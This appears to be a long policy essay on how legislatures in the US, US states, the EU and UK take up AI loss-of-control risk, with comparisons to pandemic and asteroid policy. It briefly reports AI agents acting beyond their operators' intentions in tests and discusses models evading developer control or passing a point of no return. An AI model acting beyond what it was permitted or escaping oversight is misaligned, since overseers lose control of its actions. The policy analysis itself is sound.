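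The winners' campaigns suggest that data centers were the larger concern. Gina Hinojosa, elected governor of Texas, and Annie Andrews, elected to the Senate from South Carolina, both ran on a data center moratorium. *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026) describes how Abdul El Sayed, elected to the Senate from Michigan, called for a federal agency to regulate frontier models. Manny Rutinel, who had co-sponsored Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, won a House seat with AI accountability in his platform. These are selected examples, but they show little sign of a mandate on loss of control.

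The election did more to change who sets the schedule. From January 3, 2027, Johnson and Thune will no longer decide what reaches the floor, and Democratic chairs will hold the subpoena power (Bracy, 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). Jeffries promised in September to make AI a priority, and some members had already described it as a task for 2027. Senate Democrats reelected Schumer as their leader on December 1. He had demanded the classified briefing on AI but had not said whether he supported the joint committee that his rival, Chris Van Hollen, had backed. Some incoming House chairs were lobbying against a select panel to protect their own jurisdictions (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

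### Nvidia takes over

By then Democrats had a new AI subject to investigate. On October 29 the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials believed a Chinese intelligence asset had been close to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. Huang resigned on November 12. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied its members. Records released between his resignation and reinstatement showed that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, none of which had yet shipped.

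Tech Policy Press tracks the technology investigations that lawmakers say they will pursue in the next Congress. Hendrix and Jackson sort the promises into ten groups, including AI companies and policy, Nvidia and chips, data centers, and surveillance, but there is no separate group for safety. The five newest entries in the November 24 version date from November 22 and 23. All five concern Nvidia, and they quote both Republicans and Democrats. Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation".

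The tracker records lawmakers' public statements, which depend partly on what reporters ask. Huang's return was the main news that week, so the newest entries overstate Nvidia's share of the whole agenda. They also don't show that anyone abandoned a planned safety investigation. But the sitting Congress did act faster on Nvidia than it had on the September warnings. Members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House's select committee on China interviewed Huang behind closed doors on December 1, and the Senate Banking Committee scheduled a hearing for December 3. Lawmakers also pushed for stricter export controls in the year-end defense bill.

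The Nvidia affair was easier for Congress to act on than the warnings. Lawmakers could name the people they wanted to question, and the subject already fell to the committees that oversee chip exports. Members had introduced bills on chips and China well before the scandal, and they could add new controls to a must-pass bill. Many Republicans and Democrats agreed on being tough on China, whereas rivalry with China had divided senators at the hearing on rogue AI. Congress was also back in session after the election, which partly explains why it responded faster.

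A Democratic majority can hold hearings on loss of control without Republican help, but it cannot easily legislate alone. With 56 senators, Democrats need four more votes to end debate on most bills. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, 11 and 31 more than the Democrats have. Industry pressure could also divide the majority. Haven (2026), in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures*, warns that both parties have a history of giving in to technology companies. Haven runs Data & Society, a research institute that favors stronger rules, but the concern applies especially to frontier models, because some of the companies lobbying Congress also asked it to regulate them and will want to influence the terms.

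## Do state and foreign legislatures take up different AI risks?

They do, and the difference is clearest for loss of control. California, New York and the European Union enacted laws that cover it while bills on it waited in Congress. In Britain, many MPs and peers have asked for such a law, but the government has not introduced the bill it promised. Congress has gone further than the states or the EU on autonomous weapons, because neither has power over armed forces.

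Some obstacles in Congress, such as the Senate's 60-vote rule, are rare elsewhere, but others, such as resistance from a government worried about losing AI investment, also appear in California, Brussels and London.

### Venue shopping

Advocates who lose in one legislature, or expect to, often take the issue to a more receptive body, a practice called venue shopping. Jacobson and colleagues find that the choice depends on factors including how far the decision makers already agree with the group, the odds of success and the group's resources. Sarah Pralle's "Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change" (2003) describes how environmental groups that had made little progress with British Columbia's government over its old forests turned to foreign buyers of the province's timber.

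Opponents of regulation also look for the venue most likely to side with them. AI companies have asked Congress to override state laws they dislike, and xAI challenged Colorado's discrimination law in federal court.

If venue shopping helps explain state AI laws, the same groups should be active in several legislatures, and some are. Encode lobbied for the nuclear provision in the defense bill and was one of the groups behind California's first bill on catastrophic AI risk. But state legislators also have their own reasons to act, and most state AI bills are not about catastrophic risk.

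### What the states take up

Researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University counted nearly 900 state AI bills from 2019 to 2024, fewer than the 1,208 introduced in 2025 alone, though the two counts may define an AI bill differently. Definitions greatly affect these counts. UDLAP's *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* summarizes a study that counted only 385 bills from January 2023 to October 2025.

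The bills in the VCU count covered government and business use of AI, study commissions, responsible use and effects on jobs. States have since taken up chatbot safety too. Rules on human control can also appear in laws with a different main aim. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mostly limits the state's power to restrict computing, but according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), it also requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to plan for people to take back control quickly.

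About 16 percent of the bills VCU counted became law, compared with 1.7 percent of all bills introduced in Congress in 2023 and 2024. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because Congress passes most of its AI provisions inside the NDAA. But state bills face fewer obstacles. Most state legislatures can pass a bill by simple majority, and one party often controls both chambers and the governorship. Some states also limit a chair's power to keep a bill from getting a vote. Colorado voters amended the state constitution in 1988 to require committees to consider and vote on every bill.

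Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, studied which states adopt AI laws and when. They used a list of 181 bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law, to estimate each state's chance of passing its first AI law in a given year. States were less likely to pass one when unemployment or inflation was high. States with larger economies or full Democratic control were somewhat more likely to do so, but the evidence for both was weak. Having a neighbor with an AI law made no detectable difference.

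Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators avoid AI in hard times because voters see it as a threat to jobs. That is possible, but unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic also cut many legislative sessions short. The study uses national inflation, which cannot explain why one state acted before another. It also tests about 15 possible causes with only 27 laws, too few to separate their effects reliably.

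The study's evidence on partisanship is stronger, since it covers more than 1,700 individual votes. Democrats were more likely to support consumer protections, while bills to promote the industry showed no clear partisan pattern. The parties differed little on AI votes at first, but by 2022 they were more divided on AI than on the average vote.

### California and New York

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and another advocacy group formally sponsored the bill, which California allows outside groups to do. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress. Opponents argued that it would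 punish developers for what other people did with their models, discourage companies from releasing models openly, and regulate a matter that belonged to Congress.

Wiener gave up several provisions that August, including a new state agency and criminal penalties for lying about safety. He also narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before a disaster happened. Anthropic, which had asked for some of these changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both chambers passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones used in sensitive settings could be just as dangerous.

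Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Wiener used the report to turn SB 53, a narrower bill he had already introduced, into a transparency measure, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Yes | Yes |
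| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes | No |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model will evade its developer's control. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), these developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

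New York's RAISE Act took a similar path. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it, and an early draft required yearly outside audits. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, signed it that December only after the sponsors agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. AI super PACs later attacked Bores when he ran for Congress.

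Neither state had suffered an AI catastrophe, so even a law on catastrophic risk can pass without a focusing event. In both states, committed sponsors had a detailed proposal ready, belonged to the party that controlled the legislature, and were willing to accept a much weaker version. The laws rely on disclosure, so they would do little to stop a company that published a poor plan and followed it.

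The state bills have also influenced other legislatures. The FRONTIER Act in Congress uses SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe and includes outside audits, which both states dropped. Ohio legislators introduced a voluntary version in December 2025, under which the state would license independent auditors, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

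### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, sorting AI systems by use. The proposal would ban a few uses, such as social scoring, and set strict rules for high-risk ones, such as hiring and policing. It had no chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. A company that built such a model would face few duties until someone used it for a regulated purpose.

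National governments had begun to discuss general-purpose AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but ChatGPT made the lack of rules for it obvious to the public. The Future of Life Institute had urged the EU to cover general-purpose AI since 2021, while OpenAI told officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France and Germany each had a young AI company to protect, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

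That December's compromise created two tiers of duties. All developers of general-purpose models must document them and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice that explains these duties lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers must assess.

The EU could respond to ChatGPT quickly because it already had a bill under negotiation. As with the NDAA, adding a chapter was much easier than starting a new law. Committees in the European Parliament also fought over jurisdiction, which delayed the work for months in 2021. They settled the dispute by giving two committees joint control.

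The 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act excluded AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes, because the EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power. The Act rests mainly on the EU's power to set common rules for its single market. The treaties leave national security to each member state and place defense under the common foreign and security policy, where governments usually decide unanimously and cannot adopt legislation. The final law also excludes national security. In 2018 the European Parliament called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but its resolution was not binding.

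Neither US states nor the EU has authority over national armed forces, so the absence of autonomous weapons from state agendas and the AI Act is not evidence that legislators thought the risk was small or that companies suppressed it.

### The United Kingdom

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful AI models. After winning the election, it repeated the commitment in the King's Speech, which lists the government's plans for legislation. The government has not introduced the bill, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it partly to align with the Trump administration.

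In September 2026, a minister answered a House of Lords question about superintelligence by saying that the UK government's approach is to let existing regulators oversee most AI where people use it (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government also relies on the AI Security Institute, which tests models but has no power to demand access to them. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government has struggled to agree on how far any rules should go and which risks they should address.

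On September 8 of that year, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), in *Time*, described it as part of a push in both countries. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic the same day, but MPs have to give several days' notice of such a bill, so his resignation did not prompt it. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. The government refused, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

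The signatories were only about one in 20 members of Parliament, and bills like Sobel's rarely become law. Backbenchers get a few Fridays a year for their own bills, and a single MP can block one that has run out of time for debate. Sobel's bill was due for its next stage on Friday, November 13.

Committees could raise the subject more easily. Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which on September 14 called for an AI law and a stronger oversight body, according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). The committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), deals mainly with discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, as its remit would suggest.

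On October 13 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain why they had left, then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Its November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), found that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI and identified ten gaps, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to halt a model's release. Unlike a US standing committee, a British select committee cannot send a bill to the floor.

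Debates in the full House of Commons came late. Ben Lake, an MP from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, planned to call for binding rules in a debate on October 26, according to *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026). On November 18, a local newspaper announced that he would lead the first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI (*Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, Davies, 2026), so the October debate may have been postponed or too short to count as the first.

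The UK government has replaced the promised bill with several smaller measures. On September 7 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that AI agents had acted beyond their operators' intentions in several tests, including one by the AI Security Institute. In response, he announced £115 million for work on biosecurity and a team to respond to such incidents, along with security guidance (Narayan 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). In October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The clause could do some of what the promised bill was meant to do, and the UK, like the EU, would be using a bill already before the legislature.

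Burnham told a committee of MPs on November 30 that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). But the government wants an international agreement before a domestic AI law, and plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek one (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). The government has a practical reason for this order, since American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, but seeking an agreement first also gives ministers a reason to keep delaying a domestic law.

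### Does talk of long-term risk reach lawmakers?

Before 2024, politicians in some countries may have said little about extreme AI risks even when academics were discussing them. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion articles from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 about AI. Eleven focused on long-term risks, such as human extinction. Academics wrote or co-wrote ten of these, and politicians, who usually did not discuss risk, wrote none.

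This is weak evidence that politicians avoided the subject. The paper reports 14 articles by politicians, but its table adds up to 12. With so few articles, politicians would have none on long-term risk by chance about one time in ten. One mathematician contributed to four of the 11, so academic interest was narrow too. Sweden's politicians also had another reason to stay quiet, because the EU was writing the law.

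The British letter of September 2026 shows that politicians can take up the subject later. By then they had seen real incidents, and ControlAI, the campaign group that published the letter, had a proposal they could support.

### What recurs and what does not

| Risk | Congress | California and New York | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Bills introduced | Laws requiring safety plans and incident reports | Law requiring tests and risk reduction | Backbench bill and committee reports |
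| Autonomous weapons | Limits in a committee-approved bill | No power to act | No power to act under the AI Act | House of Lords inquiry in 2023 |

In California, New York, the EU and the UK, legislators or their committees wanted stricter rules than the executives did. Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill, Governor Hochul had a New York bill rewritten, and three national governments tried to weaken a chapter of the EU's AI law. Executives may worry more about driving away investment because voters hold them responsible for the economy. Legislators can also vote for a strict bill knowing that someone else will soften it.

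Legislatures also tended to keep similar duties. Companies had to publish plans and report incidents, while bans on releasing risky models were dropped from both state bills. The EU kept more duties, including mandatory testing, but it had started with a broader law and had a larger market that companies were reluctant to leave.

The number of people who can block a bill does not explain the results well. The EU passed a law even though it needed the agreement of its Parliament and a large majority of its 27 governments. The British government has not introduced its own bill, although it usually has a majority in the House of Commons and controls most of the House's schedule. Abolishing the Senate's 60-vote rule would therefore not guarantee a federal law on frontier models, though it would remove an obstacle that California and New York did not face.

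## What moves a neglected risk onto the agenda?

California, New York and the European Union passed rules on loss of control over AI before it had caused a disaster. Congress has occasionally acted early too, on pandemic flu and on asteroids. In both cases the warning came years before any harm in the United States, specialists had a remedy ready, and no powerful industry stood to lose from that remedy. AI meets the first two conditions better than the third.

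### Laws passed before the disaster

In *Anticipatory Policymaking*, the political scientist Rob DeLeo uses the term "anticipatory problem" for a harm that people expect but have not yet suffered. He studied three of them: nanotechnology, pandemic flu and climate change. In an interview with Murphy in *Getting Ready for Disaster*, he named three things that draw policymakers' attention: focusing events, feedback on how a program is working, and indicators, which are measures of a problem such as a count of cases. For an anticipatory problem, a focusing event comes too late by definition and feedback requires a program, which leaves indicators.

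Indicators can move a risk onto the agenda without a disaster when people read them as signs that a disaster is coming. From 2004 to 2007, bird flu caused small outbreaks in Southeast Asia, and Congress passed laws to prepare for a pandemic that had not started. *Information Matters…Sometimes* (DeLeo, 2017) compares this episode with three others.

| Disease | How cases built up | Response in Congress |
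|---|---|---|
| Ebola, 1990s | Slowly | Little attention |
| Bird flu, 2004–2007 | Slowly | Several preparedness laws |
| Swine flu, 2009 | Very fast | Much attention, few new laws |
| Ebola, 2014 | Very fast | Much attention, few new laws |

DeLeo argues that slow growth gives advocates time to write proposals and build coalitions, while an emergency is over before they can. Congress spent billions of dollars on the emergencies of 2009 and 2014, but mostly to fight the outbreaks themselves.

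Four episodes can't establish a rule, and the first row shows that slow growth often leads to nothing. Other factors also helped bring about the bird flu laws. Hurricane Katrina had just exposed how badly the government handled emergencies. One of the laws shielded vaccine makers from lawsuits, which the industry wanted, and it passed as part of a must-pass defense spending bill.

AI incidents built up fast in the summer of 2026, and Congress responded as it had to swine flu, giving the issue much attention but passing no law. DeLeo's explanation fits the AI case less well, because members had bills ready but lacked the support of the people who schedule votes.

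### The search for dangerous asteroids

In 1980 a team led by the physicist Luis Alvarez and his son Walter, a geologist, proposed that an asteroid impact had killed the dinosaurs. NASA held a workshop on the danger of impacts the next year. In 1989 an asteroid about 300 meters wide passed within 700,000 kilometers of Earth, and astronomers noticed it only after it had gone by. The House then asked NASA to study how to find such objects. In 1992 a group of scientists proposed six telescopes that would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run.

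A plan to search for dangerous asteroids and comets was two years old when pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter in July 1994, leaving dark scars, some of them larger than Earth. The collision hurt nobody, but it made it harder to dismiss impacts as science fiction. That month the House science committee voted to have NASA catalog, within ten years, every comet and asteroid more than a kilometer wide that crosses Earth's orbit. NASA asked Eugene Shoemaker, who had helped discover the comet, to lead another study, and in 1998 NASA agreed with Congress to find 90 percent of the large asteroids within a decade.

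In 2005, Congress set NASA a harder target: to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters wide, which are large enough to devastate a region (National Academies, *Defending Planet Earth*, 2010). The last two columns use counts from NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025).

| Size of object | Deadline | Found | Share of estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 kilometer | 2008 | 874 | 95% |
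| Over 140 meters | 2020 | 11,373 | 45% |

NASA met the first target about three years late and missed the second by a wide margin. It told Congress in 2007 that it could not afford the new search. The expected cost of the space telescope now meant to complete that search has risen from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, and its launch has slipped from 2026 to 2028, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The telescope would then need 10 to 12 years to reach the 90 percent target, so NASA would not meet it before 2038. The mandate made the search NASA's duty but did not make Congress pay for it.

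Even so, this was an easy risk to take up. No industry causes it, so none lobbied against the search for asteroids. The first search cost a few million dollars a year. One agency and one House committee were responsible for it, and anyone could check the agency's progress. The findings were also reassuring. Observations from a NASA telescope lowered the estimated number of mid-size near-Earth asteroids from 35,000 to 19,500, according to Astronomy's *NASA space telescope finds fewer mid-size range asteroids near Earth*. No known asteroid over 140 meters has a significant chance of hitting Earth in the next century.

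AI differs from asteroids because companies build it for profit and will fight limits that cost them money. Astronomers can work out the odds of an impact from craters and orbits, while AI researchers disagree about the chance of catastrophe by factors of a thousand or more. An asteroid's orbit also stays predictable for decades, but a safety test of one AI model is a poor guide to the next. One country can search the sky on everyone's behalf, whereas an American limit on AI would not bind a developer in China.

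The asteroid search is more like measuring AI than restricting it. The House Science Committee's bill on the government's AI testing center, which no member voted against, is similar to the 1998 goal. The asteroid search gives no indication of how Congress would come to ban the release of a model.

### A draft ready in advance

The astronomers of 1992 and the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act each had a text ready before an event drew attention to it. Having a draft matters most where legislators have few staff. Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist, studied the "model bills" of the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that promotes pro-business state laws. He found that the council in effect writes bills for legislators who lack the capacity to write their own.

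Advocates for AI safety rules can give legislators ready-made bill text, and some do, but so can companies such as Google and Anthropic. A legislature that depends on such text will tend to take up the problems of whoever can afford lawyers to write it. Hertel-Fernandez reaches a similar conclusion about business groups and legislatures with few staff.

A draft bill also needs someone to promote it to legislators. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2019), in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Legislators, and Agenda Setting*, surveyed state legislators across the country about disaster preparedness and relief. Those who had contact with policy entrepreneurs were more likely to have introduced a bill on the subject, and legislators were most receptive to entrepreneurs who brought new and reliable information. The causation could run the other way, since policy entrepreneurs seek out legislators who already care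 about the issue.

*Does lobbying affect bill advancement?*, a study of three state legislatures, found that lobbying did not win over the committee members who voted on a bill but strongly predicted which bills got onto the agenda. If lobbyists mostly pick bills that are already moving, the effect is smaller than it looks. If they don't, a group that wants a hearing on a neglected risk would do better to spend more time on the chair who schedules hearings and less on counting votes.

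### Who members believe

Experiments give firmer evidence about who can persuade a legislator. In Zelizer's (2018) *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, a staff member of a state legislature's Veterans' Caucus briefed legislators one-on-one on randomly chosen bills. Legislators were 60 percent more likely to cosponsor a bill after a briefing. When the staffer pointed out the flaw in one badly drafted bill, support for it fell.

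The effect of a briefing depended on who gave it. In one of four experiments in *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023), a legislative staffer and a citizen advocate gave the same information to different legislators. The advocate was a disabled veteran whom many members knew. Legislators backed 26.7 percent of the bills the staffer briefed them on, 13.5 percent of those the advocate covered, and 16.3 percent of those on which they got no briefing.

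The staffer happened to get some of the more popular bills. After Camp and colleagues corrected for that, the staffer's effect shrank to about four percentage points, while the advocate's remained indistinguishable from zero. Three experiments with professional lobbyists for colleges also found no effect, but they measured whether legislators posted a message of support on Twitter, and hardly any did.

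These results support putting experts on the legislature's own staff. However, they come from bills that were already moving through the legislature, most of which concerned a popular cause. Zelizer found that briefings persuaded legislators who were already inclined to agree, but not the others. If a risk already divides the parties, better information could divide them further.

Congress used to have its own experts at the Office of Technology Assessment. The office wrote about 750 reports in 23 years and cost $22 million a year when Congress closed it, or about $45 million in today's money, according to Transformer. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation estimates that a replacement would cost about $100 million. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has built up a technology team of more than 100 people since 2019. Germany's parliament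 kept its own assessment office, which published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT came out.

A revived Office of Technology Assessment would probably help members of Congress write better AI rules, but it might not find neglected risks for them. The old office worked at the request of committee leaders, and a neglected risk is one they haven't asked about.

Fellows work inside members' offices, so they can raise subjects that nobody asked about. TechCongress places technologists in these offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places people with expertise in AI and other emerging technologies in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation trains conservative staff who already work on Capitol Hill or in the administration.

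Critics of the fellowships object that funders may influence which issues fellows consider important. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had long warned of catastrophic AI risks, was funding Horizon's fellows. Critics feared the fellows would steer Congress toward extreme risks and licensing rules that suited the leading companies. Others object to the fellowships' links to the technology industry. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, thinks the fellowships do good but asks why Congress relies on private money for experts it could hire.

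Congress's record doesn't suggest that the funders got what they wanted. Nearly three years after the *Politico* article, no committee had voted on a bill mainly about loss of control. A fellow may still affect which experts a member calls, and a count of bills wouldn't show that influence. Congress could remove much of the objection by paying the fellows' salaries itself and limiting outside groups to proposing candidates.

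### One member at a time

The campaign by ControlAI, the group behind the British letter on superintelligence, is the clearest test of briefing legislators individually. ControlAI began contacting UK parliamentarians in December 2024 with no connections. By May 5, 2026, about three staff had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures had signed its statement. The statement calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security and asks for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. About half of the politicians ControlAI met who did not already support the campaign signed after the meeting.

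*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), by lgonza and a co-author, compares ControlAI's campaign with eight others. Both writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, won over about 45 parliamentarians a year, and ControlAI signed them up at about twice that rate. But the comparison can't show how often such campaigns fail, because they chose the other campaigns themselves and included only well-known, fairly successful ones.

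ControlAI's success rate seems to conflict with the experiments, in which advocates changed nobody's mind. The results probably differ because politicians who agree to meet a group about extinction are already curious, and because signing a statement commits them to less than cosponsoring a bill.

Besides gathering signatures, the campaign led to two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment to the government's cybersecurity bill, which Alex Sobel proposed in March 2026. The amendment would let ministers order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency, and eleven MPs from three parties cosponsored it. The government later chose the same bill for its own AI clause, though nobody has shown that the amendment prompted it.

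Ministers control most of the British legislative agenda, and ControlAI mainly briefed people who are not ministers. From late 2024 through 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and industry or pro-AI groups, and about one with ControlAI. Two years after it began, ControlAI's campaign has not produced a government bill. By contrast, Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law got a bill into the government's program in 18 months. It had more than 120 staff, a coalition of over 100 groups and a public that already knew about climate change.

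In the US, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices over nine months, with the equivalent of about one full-time employee. It now counts more than 100 members and staff briefed since mid-2025. These figures show access but not support. The indirect effect on legislators who weren't briefed could be larger. *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* (Zelizer, 2019) found that persuading one legislator can bring along colleagues who rely on that person's judgment.

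### Numbers and coalitions

If slow-building indicators give advocates time, regular counts of AI incidents might help them as case counts did with bird flu. The reporting rules in California and New York could supply these counts. Until such reports are routine, legislators will learn mostly what companies choose to disclose, often with several cases disclosed within a few weeks.

A raw count of AI incidents would mislead. If reported incidents doubled while use of AI tripled, the rate would fall by a third. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by counting fatal accidents per flight hour, but AI has no agreed equivalent. DeLeo warns that public health is unusual because few people dispute its numbers, whereas climate measurements are constantly attacked. AI companies would have a strong incentive to dispute what counts as an incident.

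Evidence of a problem also depends on politicians to bring it onto the agenda, even when the facts are hard to dispute. *The policy agenda effects of problem indicators*, a study of seven countries, starts from this premise. Hawley and Blumenthal played that role for the 2026 incidents by citing them when they asked for a vote.

Their partnership shows the value and limits of a cross-party coalition. A risk that only one party champions can drop off the agenda after an election. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 British MPs at its peak and 49 after the Conservatives lost in 2024. But sponsors from both parties are not enough, since the main bills on loss of control had them and none had reached the floor by the election. It also helps if a sponsor holds a senior seat on the right committee.

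### What a false alarm costs

When advocates warn of a disaster that doesn't happen, legislators may ignore the next warning. In 1976 Congress paid for a mass vaccination against swine flu after a soldier in New Jersey died of it. The government planned to vaccinate 151 million adults, according to *DEE-FENSE! DEE-FENSE!* in Issues in Science and Technology. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the program when a small number of people developed a paralyzing illness.

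The affair embarrassed the government for years, but it did not stop Congress from preparing for bird flu three decades later. Astronomers recovered faster from a false alarm in 1998. That March they announced that a large asteroid might hit Earth in 2028, then withdrew the warning a day later when older photographs gave a better orbit. Two months later, NASA committed to searching for such asteroids. Astronomers agreed to check one another's calculations before going public, and in 1999 they adopted a scale from 0 to 10 for rating how dangerous an object is.

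AI researchers have no such procedure. The warnings that Jacob Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo gave in September 2026 said the event might not happen, but both mentioned dates, and opponents will quote the dates anyway. Successful prevention looks the same from outside as a false alarm. DeLeo notes that nobody could test the bird flu plans because there was no outbreak.

### The dispute over warning shots

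Some people who worry about AI expect a "warning shot", a disaster small enough to survive but frightening enough to make governments act. Early writing on AI safety often assumed there would be none, because a system would seem harmless until it was too powerful to stop. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that this assumption has weakened because AI systems are strong at some tasks and weak at others, so they may fail visibly before they become dangerous. The incidents of 2026 support that view.

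Americans responded to the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957 by racing harder. Within a year, Congress had created NASA and passed a large program of science education. Sputnik is the optimists' favorite example, and *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* presents it as a shock that changed institutions. But the precedent is worrying for anyone who hopes that an AI disaster will slow development, particularly if the disaster involves a Chinese system.

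A government can also respond without addressing the cause. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that officials may spend money on helping society withstand AI failures, which relieves the pressure to prevent them. Britain did some of this in September 2026 when it funded biosecurity and an incident team.

Another argument against waiting for a disaster is that people learn from one only if they already understand what it means. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* makes this argument and calls it callous to hope for a disaster at all. The reaction to Coxon's resignation partly supports the claim about learning, since more members of Congress spoke up then than after the summer's security failures.

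The most serious objection comes from *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, which argues that AI could pass a point of no return before a convincing warning shot happens. The paper defines a convincing warning shot as one after which more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. No incident in 2026 came close to this standard, since only dozens of the 535 members of Congress called for action, and few of them wanted to stop development.

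Engineers may also not learn from an accident what to fix. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA found the cause and changed its methods, according to *Will there be warning shots?* on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But developers often can't explain why an AI model behaved as it did. Without an explanation, legislators can require shutdown controls or slow all developers down, but they can't write a rule that fixes the specific fault, as a new wiring standard would.

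Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, concludes that governments should act before another warning shot. Miotti leads ControlAI, whose briefings are an attempt to get action without one. People who expect warning shots to help mostly want advocates to prepare for them, which also means drafting bills and briefing members now. Every bill in Congress that has not become law dies when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, so after an incident that month sponsors would first have to reintroduce their bills and wait for committees to organize.
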